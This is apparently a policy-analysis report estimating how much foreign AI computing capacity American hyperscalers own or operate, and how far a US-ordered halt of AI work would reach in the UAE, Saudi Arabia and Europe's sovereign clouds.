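xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Memphis data centers. This is probably an underestimate of what it owned, since Epoch AI counted most chips only once they were running. Tesla told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025.

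Together the three have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 7.6 percent of a world total of 20 million. If nearly all of these chips are in the United States, *N* is at least about 8. The true value must be somewhat higher, because other neoclouds, national laboratories and ordinary companies also own chips there. The other neoclouds may not add much. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which would give those 15 less than about 4 percent of world capacity in total, including their chips in Europe.

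Companies and governments other than the hyperscalers own 29 percent of world capacity. If 10 of those 29 percentage points are in China, the other 19 are split between the United States and the rest of the world. Each point located in a country such as France or Singapore lowers the upper limit on *N* by one point.

The best evidence for foreign-owned capacity outside the United States is Nvidia's revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", which made up 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. This is a marketing term without a strict definition, but Epoch AI explains that in practice it refers to projects meant to strengthen the AI capabilities or independence of a country other than the United States. National governments usually promote these projects, but companies own most of them, including many foreign neoclouds, so the 15 percent is not an estimate of what states own. Nvidia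 has said that the demand comes mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI infers that any overlap with the hyperscalers' foreign sites is small.

If sovereign projects had taken 15 percent of Nvidia's sales every year since 2022, they would have about 10 percent of the world's AI capacity, since Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of it. They probably took less in the early years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so 2025 probably accounts for around two-thirds of everything it has sold since 2022. If sovereign projects had taken 15 percent of sales in 2025 and nothing before then, they would have about 7 percent of the world total.

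Subtracting 7 to 10 points from the 19 leaves 9 to 12 for *N*. The lower limit from CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla is 8, so *N* is probably between 8 and 12. The hyperscalers would then own 25 to 39 percent of all foreign capacity, and 39 to 61 percent of the capacity outside both the United States and China. If *N* is 10, the shares are 32 and 50 percent. The 48 percent that Richardson and colleagues found is within the second range, but it measures who operates sites rather than who owns chips.

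The highest value in the table, 16, looks implausible. It would leave only three points outside the United States and China for everyone other than the hyperscalers, and sovereign projects alone seem to have bought more than twice that.

Both limits could be wrong. CoreWeave may have enough chips abroad to bring *N* below 8. *N* could also be above the upper limit, because Nvidia describes sovereign AI by the countries where its customers are based, and customers may install their chips elsewhere. For example, a Dutch neocloud can build in Texas. If a third of the sovereign chips were in the United States, the upper limit on *N* would rise by two or three points.

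### How sensitive the result is

The calculation depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors matter. If *H* is off by one point, the hyperscalers' share of all foreign capacity changes by about four points, and their share outside the United States and China by about six. With *N* at 10, a one-point error in *U* changes each share by only two or three points, because it also changes total foreign capacity. Errors of that size are likely. For instance, *H* would fall by about one point if Google's TPU count were at the bottom of its range.

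Epoch AI has also given a lower figure for *H*, writing in its newsletter that the five companies control "about two-thirds" of the world's computing capacity, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024. This may only be a loose rounding of the 71 percent. But if *H* were 67 and *N* were 8, the hyperscalers' foreign capacity would be only 3 percent of the world total, and their share of all foreign capacity would fall from 25 to 11 percent.

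The top of the range is more reliable because it does not depend on *H*. The world outside the United States and China has 18 percent of capacity. If sovereign projects have at least 7 of those points, the hyperscalers can have at most 11. That limit depends on the import data and on Nvidia's account of its own sales. It would be lower with the older shares from Pilz and colleagues, which leave only 10 points outside the two countries. Sovereign projects would then account for most or all of those points, leaving little for the hyperscalers or anyone else. The hyperscalers often build abroad, so it seems more likely that the older list missed many foreign sites.

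The dates do not match either. The owner figures stop at the end of 2025, while the import figures came out in October 2026 and presumably include some of that year's trade. The gap matters because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that pace, the chips sold in the first half of 2026 would have more than half as much computing power as the whole stock at the end of 2025.

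Ownership may have shifted during those months. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue to 53 percent for that quarter. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic could own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Such shifts would change the American share abroad only if the chips are abroad, because for chips that stay in the United States, *H* falls by as much as *N* rises.

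Delivery delays can also distort the estimate. Chip designers usually book a sale when they hand over the chips to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and customs officers record the finished server later. Chips in between already have an owner in the sales data but may not yet appear in their final country in the customs data. Because *H* and *U* are both shares of a total, this distorts the result only if some buyers or countries wait longer than others. There is little evidence on whether they do, though a country building its first large data centers could well wait longer than Virginia or Texas.

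Joint ventures make ownership hard to assign. Epoch AI, for example, credits xAI with all of the Colossus 2 data center, although outside investors own part of it. In the United States, such errors mostly move chips between *H* and *N* and therefore cancel. Abroad, however, crediting chips to the wrong partner directly changes the estimated American share, as it would if a hyperscaler and a local company shared a site in Asia.

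The estimate that China has 10 percent of the world's capacity is another source of error. It is about twice Chinese companies' share in the owner dataset. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 3 percent of the world total, may explain much of the gap. If the 10 percent omits some smuggled chips, China has more of the world's capacity and other foreign countries have less. The hyperscalers' share of all foreign capacity would stay the same, but their share outside the United States and China would rise. With *N* at 10, moving three percentage points to China would raise that share from 50 to 60 percent.

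The assumption that the hyperscalers own almost nothing in China seems fairly safe. To run AI data centers there, they would need the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, and Epoch AI knows of no case of them buying those chips for that purpose. Oracle rents AI capacity to Chinese customers, but reportedly from data centers in other countries. If the assumption were wrong by one percent of world capacity, the 50 percent figure would fall to 44 percent.

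Better data may soon exist for a few countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires a license for shipping any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The department could use the license applications and monthly reports to work out how much of the new capacity in those five countries belongs to American companies. It would still have to estimate who owns the chips that arrived before the rule.

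## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Companies need an American license to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf, so US officials can influence who owns the computing capacity there before it is built. They can let an American cloud company install its own chips in Abu Dhabi, or let an Emirati company buy them. A halt that relies on hyperscalers would cover chips owned by the American company but might miss those owned by the Emirati one. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia together plan more than 11 gigawatts of AI data centers, nearly six times the power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

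### The ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to set rules for AI chip exports to the whole world. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided countries into three groups. Eighteen favored countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a numerical limit. The department would by default refuse sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The remaining countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced limits that depended on who would own the chips.

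An American cloud company could apply to become a "Universal Validated End User", which would let it ship chips to its data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could place at most 25 percent outside the United States and the favored countries, with at most 7 percent in any one of these other countries.

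The rule measured computing power by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limits can be converted into H100-equivalents. The table shows the limits for an American company with a million H100-equivalents alongside those for local buyers.

| Owner of the chips | Limit in the rule | H100-equivalents |
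|---|---|---|
| American company with a fleet of one million | 50% outside the United States | 500,000 |
| The same company | 25% outside the United States and the favored countries | 250,000 |
| The same company | 7% in any one of those other countries | 70,000 |
| All buyers without special status in one such country | 790 million points, 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government had an agreement with Washington | Up to twice as much | about 100,000 |
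| One approved national company in one such country | 5,064 million points by 2027 | about 320,000 |

The American company would need to place chips in at least four countries to use its full 25 percent, because three countries at 7 percent each total only 21 percent. Those chips would also count toward the 50 percent, leaving room for 250,000 more in places such as Norway or Japan.

This one company could install more chips in the UAE than all ordinary Emirati buyers combined. The gap would have widened, because the American ceilings were percentages of a growing fleet while the country cap was a fixed number. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents, so the 7 percent ceiling would have let them place about a million in a single country, 20 times the cap on ordinary local buyers. The 50 percent ceiling on capacity abroad would hardly have constrained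 the hyperscalers as a group, since they probably keep only 10 to 15 percent of their capacity outside the United States.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the "National Validated End User" status in the last row of the table as a way for trusted companies to serve local and government customers. Each company had a separate allowance that did not count toward the country cap, so two approved Emirati companies could have had 640,000 H100-equivalents between them. They would have needed an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments and would have had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips. A state-backed company could therefore have become a large owner under the rule, but only with Washington's approval.

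Ownership also mattered more than operation, because the percentage ceilings applied to chips that an American company, its parent or its subsidiaries owned. If a hyperscaler had run chips belonging to an Emirati company, those chips would have counted against the Emirati company's allowance, and the hyperscaler would have needed its own authorisation. So an American company planning a very large Gulf site had a reason to buy the chips itself, which would have put them in the narrowest of the three sets, hyperscaler-owned capacity.

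The rule also barred approved companies from using the chips to train the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries without permission, though they could run finished models there.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Compliance was due to begin on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau objected that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement.

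### Licenses by negotiation

Two days later, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a new framework between the two governments, under which the Emirati technology company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers.

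Reuters reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement, still in draft, would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. Neither government confirmed the split at the time.

The draft would have allowed far more computing capacity than the Diffusion Rule. An Nvidia Blackwell chip performs roughly two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 500,000 of them would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year. G42's one-fifth share would be 250,000 a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have reached a total of 320,000 by the end of 2027, and only as an approved national company.

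The licenses announced later that year were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft said that month that it had licenses to ship the equivalent of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE, or about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

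On those two figures, G42 has about three-quarters of the licensed computing power and Microsoft a quarter, almost the reverse of the draft's 80–20 split. The comparison leaves out any licenses held by other American companies, and the government normally keeps license details confidential. American companies may also run some of the chips licensed to G42. The announced licenses therefore neither confirm nor rule out the 80–20 split, which is best treated as an early intention.

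Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, said in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived and more shipments were coming. He did not give a number.

The Trump administration also created a general program for such sales, the American AI Exports Program, under a July 2025 executive order. The program invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, software, models and related services for foreign buyers, and offers diplomatic and financial support for the selected packages. Applicants must explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, but the order does not require the builders, owners or operators to be American. The program could therefore spread American chips widely without adding much American-owned capacity.

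### Who has which role at Stargate UAE

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies' roles are clearer for the buildings than for the chips.

G42 controls the site. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company chose the land in June 2025, when it was empty desert (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026), but this does not establish who holds title to it. The developer is Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). G42 says it is also paying for the buildings, and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*). Oracle, which already rents capacity to OpenAI, will probably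 run the machines and OpenAI will use them.

G42 is a company, but it belongs among the sovereign operators because it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 for a minority stake, which would not let it order G42 to close a site.

The main uncertainty is who will own the chips. The New Arab reports that the partners plan to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, and Xiao has said that the campus will also use a very large chip that G42 developed with the American company Cerebras. Either G42 or Oracle could buy the Nvidia chips. Judging by OpenAI's site in Abilene, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi should hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, but G42's November 2025 authorisation would cover only a third of them. The rest would need either further licences for G42 or a different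 owner.

The Diffusion Rule would have made it hard for one company to own all the chips at this site. A hundred thousand GB300s are about 250,000 H100-equivalents, just under the 270,000 that the rule allowed an approved national company by the end of 2026. Oracle could not have owned them all, because its share of Nvidia's sales suggests a fleet of around a million H100-equivalents, which would have limited it to about 70,000 in the UAE. To own the full gigawatt, a single American company would have needed a fleet of about 18 million H100-equivalents, close to the number sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

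### How much is running

No capacity is confirmed to be running at Stargate UAE. In October 2025, G42 expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional page from UAE Preferred, gave the third quarter of 2026 for the first part. In February 2026, Xiao said that by the summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter. In May, the ambassador expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon". On October 27, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described that capacity as awaited.

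Stargate UAE does not yet add anything to either side of the count. Its first 200 megawatts would equal 7 percent of the computing capacity outside the United States and China, if that capacity is 3.6 million H100-equivalents (18 percent of about 20 million). The full gigawatt would equal about a third. Its actual share on completion will be lower, because other countries will also have added chips by then.

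The remaining 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Zanon notes that the whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Even if G42 can supply that power, it would need about 2 million more chips, and every shipment would depend on a license.

### Humain and its American partners

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and has larger ambitions, with even less evidence that it can afford them. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that the company was going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 megawatts, and 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. Humain can also borrow, and the state can add more money, but the plan would cost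 far more than the company is raising.

The November 2025 license points to a similar scale. At about 500 chips per megawatt, 35,000 GB300s would fill a data center of around 70 megawatts. That could run finished models for many users but would be far too small to train a frontier model.

American companies would have very different degrees of control over Humain's projects with them. In November 2025, Amazon and Humain announced plans for up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh that would offer Amazon's cloud services. If Amazon runs the machines, a halt would apply to them even if Humain owned them. Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data center with xAI. Because xAI is not a hyperscaler, an order to the five hyperscalers would not cover this site, though the US government could send xAI a separate order. A third project is a joint venture with the hardware companies AMD and Cisco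 to build up to a gigawatt by 2030. Neither company runs a large public cloud, and selling equipment to a site does not give a company a simple way to stop the site's work.

### The strikes of March 2026

In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers in the UAE and hit a site in Bahrain, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that services from the two Emirati sites were still disrupted in September.

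In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a target. Iran had already attacked the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

The main documented effect has been on the layout of the larger campus. G42 originally planned to put all 5 gigawatts on one site of ten square miles. Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was revising this plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Reuters via The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of smaller data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and underground sites. The most sensitive work, including military work, might go inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

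Work on the first gigawatt is expected to continue. G42 told Reuters that the campus was progressing as planned, though it was continuously reviewing the details. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that state-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking measures to protect their staff. The strikes may still have contributed to the delay of the first 200 megawatts, but the reports do not establish that.

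Splitting the campus into many sites would make it less useful for training, though the sites could still serve users well. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among 25 sites, each would have 200 megawatts, which is small for a frontier training run unless engineers can link several sites.

The attacks could also shift ownership of the chips from American companies toward the Emirati state. An American company with sites in many countries can invest somewhere safer, whereas the UAE wants the capacity on its own territory and can pay for air defenses from public funds. This is still only a prediction. The American partners in Stargate UAE have not left, and OpenAI told Reuters that the project was making progress.

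### Where each project falls

The table sorts the projects by the three sets. Several entries are conditional because their classification could still change depending on who owns the chips or which operator is chosen.

| Project | Ownership | Operator | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon's chips | Amazon | Hyperscaler-owned |
| Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE | Microsoft's chips | Microsoft | Hyperscaler-owned |
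| Stargate UAE | G42 pays for the buildings; G42 or Oracle may own the chips | Oracle and OpenAI | Hyperscaler-owned if Oracle buys the chips, otherwise hyperscaler-operated |
| Other 4 gigawatts of the UAE campus | G42 leads the project | Not settled | Depends on the operator |
| Humain's site with Amazon | Humain or Amazon | Amazon, if it runs its own cloud there | Hyperscaler-owned or hyperscaler-operated |
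| Humain's site with xAI | Humain or xAI | Humain or xAI | American only in the broadest set, and only if xAI owns the chips or runs the site |
| Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Shared | Probably Humain or the venture | Probably outside the halt |
| Chips that G42 or Humain owns and runs alone | State-backed company | The same company | Outside the halt |

### Whether the deals extend American reach

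Supporters of the deals can argue that if Oracle runs Stargate UAE, an American company will control the passwords and customer accounts, and be able to cancel jobs, at a site that G42 built. Without the deal, the UAE might have run its own data centers or found a Chinese partner. Al Otaiba has said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. The US government can also attach conditions to each license, and G42 and Humain have reason to comply because they will need many more chips.

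That leverage gives Washington strong influence over the Gulf's long-term plans but little power to stop a training run on short notice. Refusing new licenses doesn't affect chips already installed, which can keep running for years. If chips keep improving at their historical rate, after three years without new ones the UAE would be using hardware about half as cost-effective as its rivals' newest.

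Physical control is also more concentrated in Abu Dhabi than in the Norwegian example, where the landlord, the owner of the chips and the host government were separate and an American operator might have exploited disagreements among them. At Stargate UAE, the landlord is G42, a company controlled by the host country's national security adviser. If the UAE opposed a halt, G42 could lock out Oracle's staff and try to restart the chips with its own engineers. It would probably have a better chance of succeeding than an ordinary property company, because it has built and run AI systems for years.

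Saseendran reports that Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, the UAE's interior minister, said the country treats the data of other nations and companies like embassies protected by law. That might reassure foreign customers worried about searches of their files, but it would not give American officials any authority over the building or its power supply.

The effect on a halt also depends on where the chips would otherwise have gone. Suppose Nvidia can make only a fixed number, so each chip sold to the Gulf is one that another buyer does not get. Hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the world's AI capacity. If the displaced buyers resemble existing owners, about 71 of every 100 chips sent to the Gulf would otherwise have gone to hyperscalers. The deals would then increase a halt's coverage only if hyperscalers owned or operated more than about 71 percent of the chips in the Gulf.

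The draft UAE agreement is close to that threshold. If hyperscalers took all of the American companies' 80 percent share, coverage would rise by nine chips in every hundred. If an eighth of that share went to other American companies, such as OpenAI or a neocloud, coverage would not rise. Coverage would be higher if Oracle also ran chips that G42 owned, although G42 could take those back more easily than chips that Oracle owned. Most of Humain's plans look worse on this test, since only the site with Amazon has a hyperscaler in an obvious operating role.

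The calculation assumes that chips are scarce. If Nvidia could make extra chips for the Gulf, other buyers would not lose any, and every chip that G42 or Humain ran alone would add to the capacity that a halt would not reach. The argument about Chinese competition also matters less to this calculation than it does to diplomacy. Huawei makes a limited number of AI chips, so any it sold to Saudi Arabia would otherwise mostly have gone to Chinese buyers, whom a halt would not reach either.

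The UAE deal could modestly extend American reach if hyperscalers end up owning or running most of the campus, as the draft intended. The licenses announced by the end of 2025 do not yet show that they will. A policy that discouraged American companies from building abroad would make it less likely, and President Trump's threatened tax on those companies could have that effect. If American companies stayed away, G42 would still have the land, the buildings and a license to buy 35,000 chips, and it could look for a non-American operator.

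## Europe's cloud regions, sovereign clouds and public supercomputers

American companies have run cloud data centers in Europe for more than a decade, and some European governments now want to make sure that Washington could not switch them off. American cloud companies have responded with separate "sovereign clouds". In France, a European company runs a cloud on American software. The European Union (EU) is paying for computers of its own. A shutdown ordered by Washington would affect these arrangements very differently. Several of the largest European projects are still only plans.

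### How much capacity Europe has

*Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, puts Europe's share of world AI capacity at roughly 5 percent and forecasts that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The estimate is based on a database of publicly known or announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), a review by the think tank The Future Society, also gives about 5 percent, but for the EU alone, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU below 5 percent. These estimates are probably not independent, because The Future Society's shares for the United States and China match those in Epoch AI's supercomputer list, which Europe 2031 used.

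Europe's share may be less than 5 percent. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and that the total is growing about 2.2 times a year. That would make 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and 2 gigawatts would be only 3 percent of that. The comparison with Amazon's Project Rainier by Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggests a lower share. That campus had only about 2.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, but it had more capacity than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. For Europe to have had 5 percent, about half of its capacity would have had to be at minor or unreported sites.

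Any uncounted AI capacity would most likely be in ordinary hyperscaler data centers. Europe 2031 leaves out sites that their owners do not describe as AI data centers, though it expects these to hold little AI capacity.

### Who owns it

Nobody has published the hyperscalers' share of Europe's AI capacity. According to a hearing record from France's Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 percent of the European cloud market. That figure covers all cloud services, including storage and ordinary servers, and excludes Meta's European data centers, which mainly serve Meta's own products.

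In the Oxford group's second census, the EU had 27 cloud regions with AI chips. European companies ran only six such regions worldwide, so American and Chinese companies must have run at least 21 of the 27. American companies probably ran most of those 21, though region counts are a poor guide to size.

The census left out neoclouds, which also matter in Europe. Most of the continent's AI capacity is in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031, and neoclouds such as Nscale and Nebius have built there. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers are mainly based in five countries, three of them European. Both facts suggest that the hyperscalers have a smaller share of Europe's AI capacity than of its cloud market. The sales and customs data implied that they own 39 to 61 percent of capacity outside the United States and China. For Europe, 40 to 70 percent seems reasonable, and half is a usable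 middle figure. If Europe has 5 percent of the world's capacity and the hyperscalers own half of it, their European capacity is about 2.5 percent of the world total.

The table shows how an order to the hyperscalers would affect each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Status | Effect of an American order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hyperscaler regions | American hyperscalers | The same companies | Running | Stops at once if the company obeys |
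| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | German subsidiaries of Amazon | Amazon staff in the EU | Running since January 2026 | Stops quickly if the German managers obey; otherwise weakens over time |
| S3NS | Thales controls the company; Google has a minority stake | S3NS staff in France | Running | Does not stop at once; weakens as updates are lost |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Public bodies | Public research centers | Running | Does not stop |
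| AI gigafactories | Not settled | Not settled | No construction as of June 2026 | Depends on the operator |
| MGX campus in France | A French, Emirati and American partnership | Not settled | Planned to open in 2028 | Probably does not stop |

### Ordinary cloud regions

Amazon alone has eight ordinary cloud regions in Europe, six of them in EU countries, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, a presentation by an Amazon technologist (Isik, 2026). In these regions Amazon runs the control plane, the software that allocates computing resources and enforces the provider's rules. According to S&P Global, "Whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure." A company with that control could obey an American order to stop work in Frankfurt or Dublin without needing its local staff.

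Microsoft told customers in 2025 that it would take the US government to court if the Trump administration pressed providers to shut down services in Europe, according to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*. A lawsuit could delay a shutdown considerably if a judge suspended the order early. But Microsoft might have to comply while the case went on, and would have to if it lost.

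Individual Europeans have already lost services this way. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025. *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's summary of a French parliamentary inquiry, presents his sudden loss of digital services as evidence that a cut-off is no longer hypothetical. However, the United States has well-established powers to sanction individuals, and closing one person's accounts costs a company almost nothing, while a halt across Europe would cost the hyperscalers a large part of their business.

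An order in 2026 came closer to a halt. According to The Future Society, an export-control directive of June 12 required Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. That January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for renting American computing power from abroad. Washington may therefore find it easier to justify an order against foreign customers than one that also applies to Americans. Even the narrower order could stop most AI work in Europe's ordinary cloud regions, because so many of their customers are not American.

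### Amazon's sovereign cloud in Germany

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg on January 15, 2026. Amazon has committed €7.8 billion to it, including staff and training. The company has not said how many AI chips the service has. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the whole sum would pay for roughly 300 megawatts of AI data centers. The service's AI capacity is probably far smaller, because most cloud customers need ordinary servers and storage.

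AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three German companies owned by a German parent. One owns and operates the infrastructure, another employs the staff who run the services, and the third holds the certificates that prove the cloud's identity to other computers. Amazon.com wholly owns the parent, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026). The capacity is therefore hyperscaler-owned under the definitions used for the Gulf projects.

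However, only EU residents who work in the EU may control daily operations, enter the data centers or provide support. The cloud has its own systems for billing, user permissions and internet addresses. An American engineer who helped build services for it wrote on the forum Hacker News that he could see nothing inside it, even in software his own team develops. He said his team has to talk a colleague in Europe through any repair, so a problem that would normally take a day or two to fix can take a month. The account is anonymous, but it is more persuasive than the company's marketing because the engineer was complaining.

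Amazon is also gradually moving from staff who are EU residents to staff who are EU citizens. This closes a legal gap, because an American citizen living in Berlin is an EU resident, but the US government could still claim authority over her personally under the nationality principle.

Isik says the cloud could run "indefinitely" without contact with the rest of the world, and that authorised staff in Europe have independent access to a copy of the source code. The copy would let them repair and maintain the software without American help, but this would be hard. The service launched with about 90 products, and the engineer's account suggests that repairs are slow even with American colleagues on the phone. Staff would also need replacement chips, which European factories do not make. Isik's claim is probably right for a few months but optimistic for several years.

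These measures offer little protection against an order that comes through the owner. As the only shareholder, Amazon could tell the German directors to stop AI work, and replace them if they refused. One of the two directors also runs Amazon's cloud sales in Germany and central Europe. The advisory board has a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest, but it can only advise, and AWS lists three of its five members as Amazon employees.

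InfoQ collected several such objections. One critic, Sebastian Vogelsang, asked what legal or technical mechanism would prevent Amazon or the US government from having the infrastructure disabled. In a presentation published ten months later, Isik answers much of the technical part of that question but does not explain what the German directors would do if their only shareholder ordered them to stop running the service. *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, an assessment by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, calls the service a "tremendous advancement" but notes that Amazon in the United States retains overall control of it.

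Germany or the EU could provide the missing protection by forbidding the directors to carry out the halt. The EU's blocking statute already prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, but it applies only to the laws listed in its annex. Officials would have to add the halt to that list or pass an emergency law. If Amazon's order arrived before they did, local staff could shut down the machines within hours. With several weeks' warning, a European government would have a good chance of keeping them running.

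Amazon says it has not given the US government any data that business or government customers store outside the United States since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020. That record is only limited evidence that these customers are independent of Amazon, because a company that cannot read a customer's files, and so can truthfully refuse to hand them over, can still switch off the machine that holds them.

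### French control of Google's software

S3NS, a French company controlled by the defense group Thales, runs a cloud called PREMI3NS on Google's technology. Google is thought to own about 20 percent of S3NS, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), a note from the research firm Futurum. French rules limit Google's stake to 24 percent, and Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* reports that all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. Google therefore cannot dismiss S3NS's directors, whereas Amazon could dismiss those in Brandenburg.

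Ownership of the machines is less clear. Patience describes them as "dedicated Google infrastructure", while Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes the infrastructure as S3NS's own. If Google owns them, it might have a contractual right to take them back, but it would need French courts or S3NS's cooperation to do so. Only S3NS employees operate the service, from data centers in France.

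France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, approved S3NS's cloud service for three years on December 17, 2025. Its *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) certifies that the service offers protection from non-European law. A French deputy disagreed in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, arguing that S3NS and Bleu, a similar service based on Microsoft's technology, look French but still depend on American technology.

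Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, addressed that objection under oath in April 2026, arguing that every cloud with ANSSI's approval uses some non-European technology, so what matters is who operates it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Google does not help run S3NS day to day and cannot interrupt the service. Software updates arrive every day, and French staff can inspect the source code and test each update before installing it. Strubel admitted that such checks cannot find every flaw.

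Strubel was much less confident about a long interruption. He said that if Google stopped sending updates, security would deteriorate quickly, as it would in any cloud, and that nobody in Europe has a solution to a general loss of American or Chinese technology. When a member of the inquiry asked how long a service could run without updates, he did not give a number.

Losing software updates would probably make S3NS a poor commercial service long before it made the company's chips useless for training. A public cloud has thousands of users connecting over the internet and needs constant security patches, because researchers disclose about 50,000 software vulnerabilities a year. A single training run needs far fewer connections, so if the French government decided to protect one, engineers could isolate the cluster from the internet and leave its software unchanged for months.

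S3NS does not appear to have enough chips yet to matter for frontier-scale capacity, and neither it nor Thales has announced a cluster near that scale. Its customers can rent Nvidia H100s in groups of eight, and one customer, the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, has asked for smaller allocations. About thirty customers tried the service before its approval. As of March 2026, S3NS planned to add Google's tools for running AI models in the second half of the year, at first only for openly published models.

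Google is preparing a similar dedicated region in Germany but had not announced who would operate it or how by March 2026. If a German company ran it on the S3NS model, a halt would not stop it immediately. If Google ran it, the region would be much more like Amazon's in Brandenburg.

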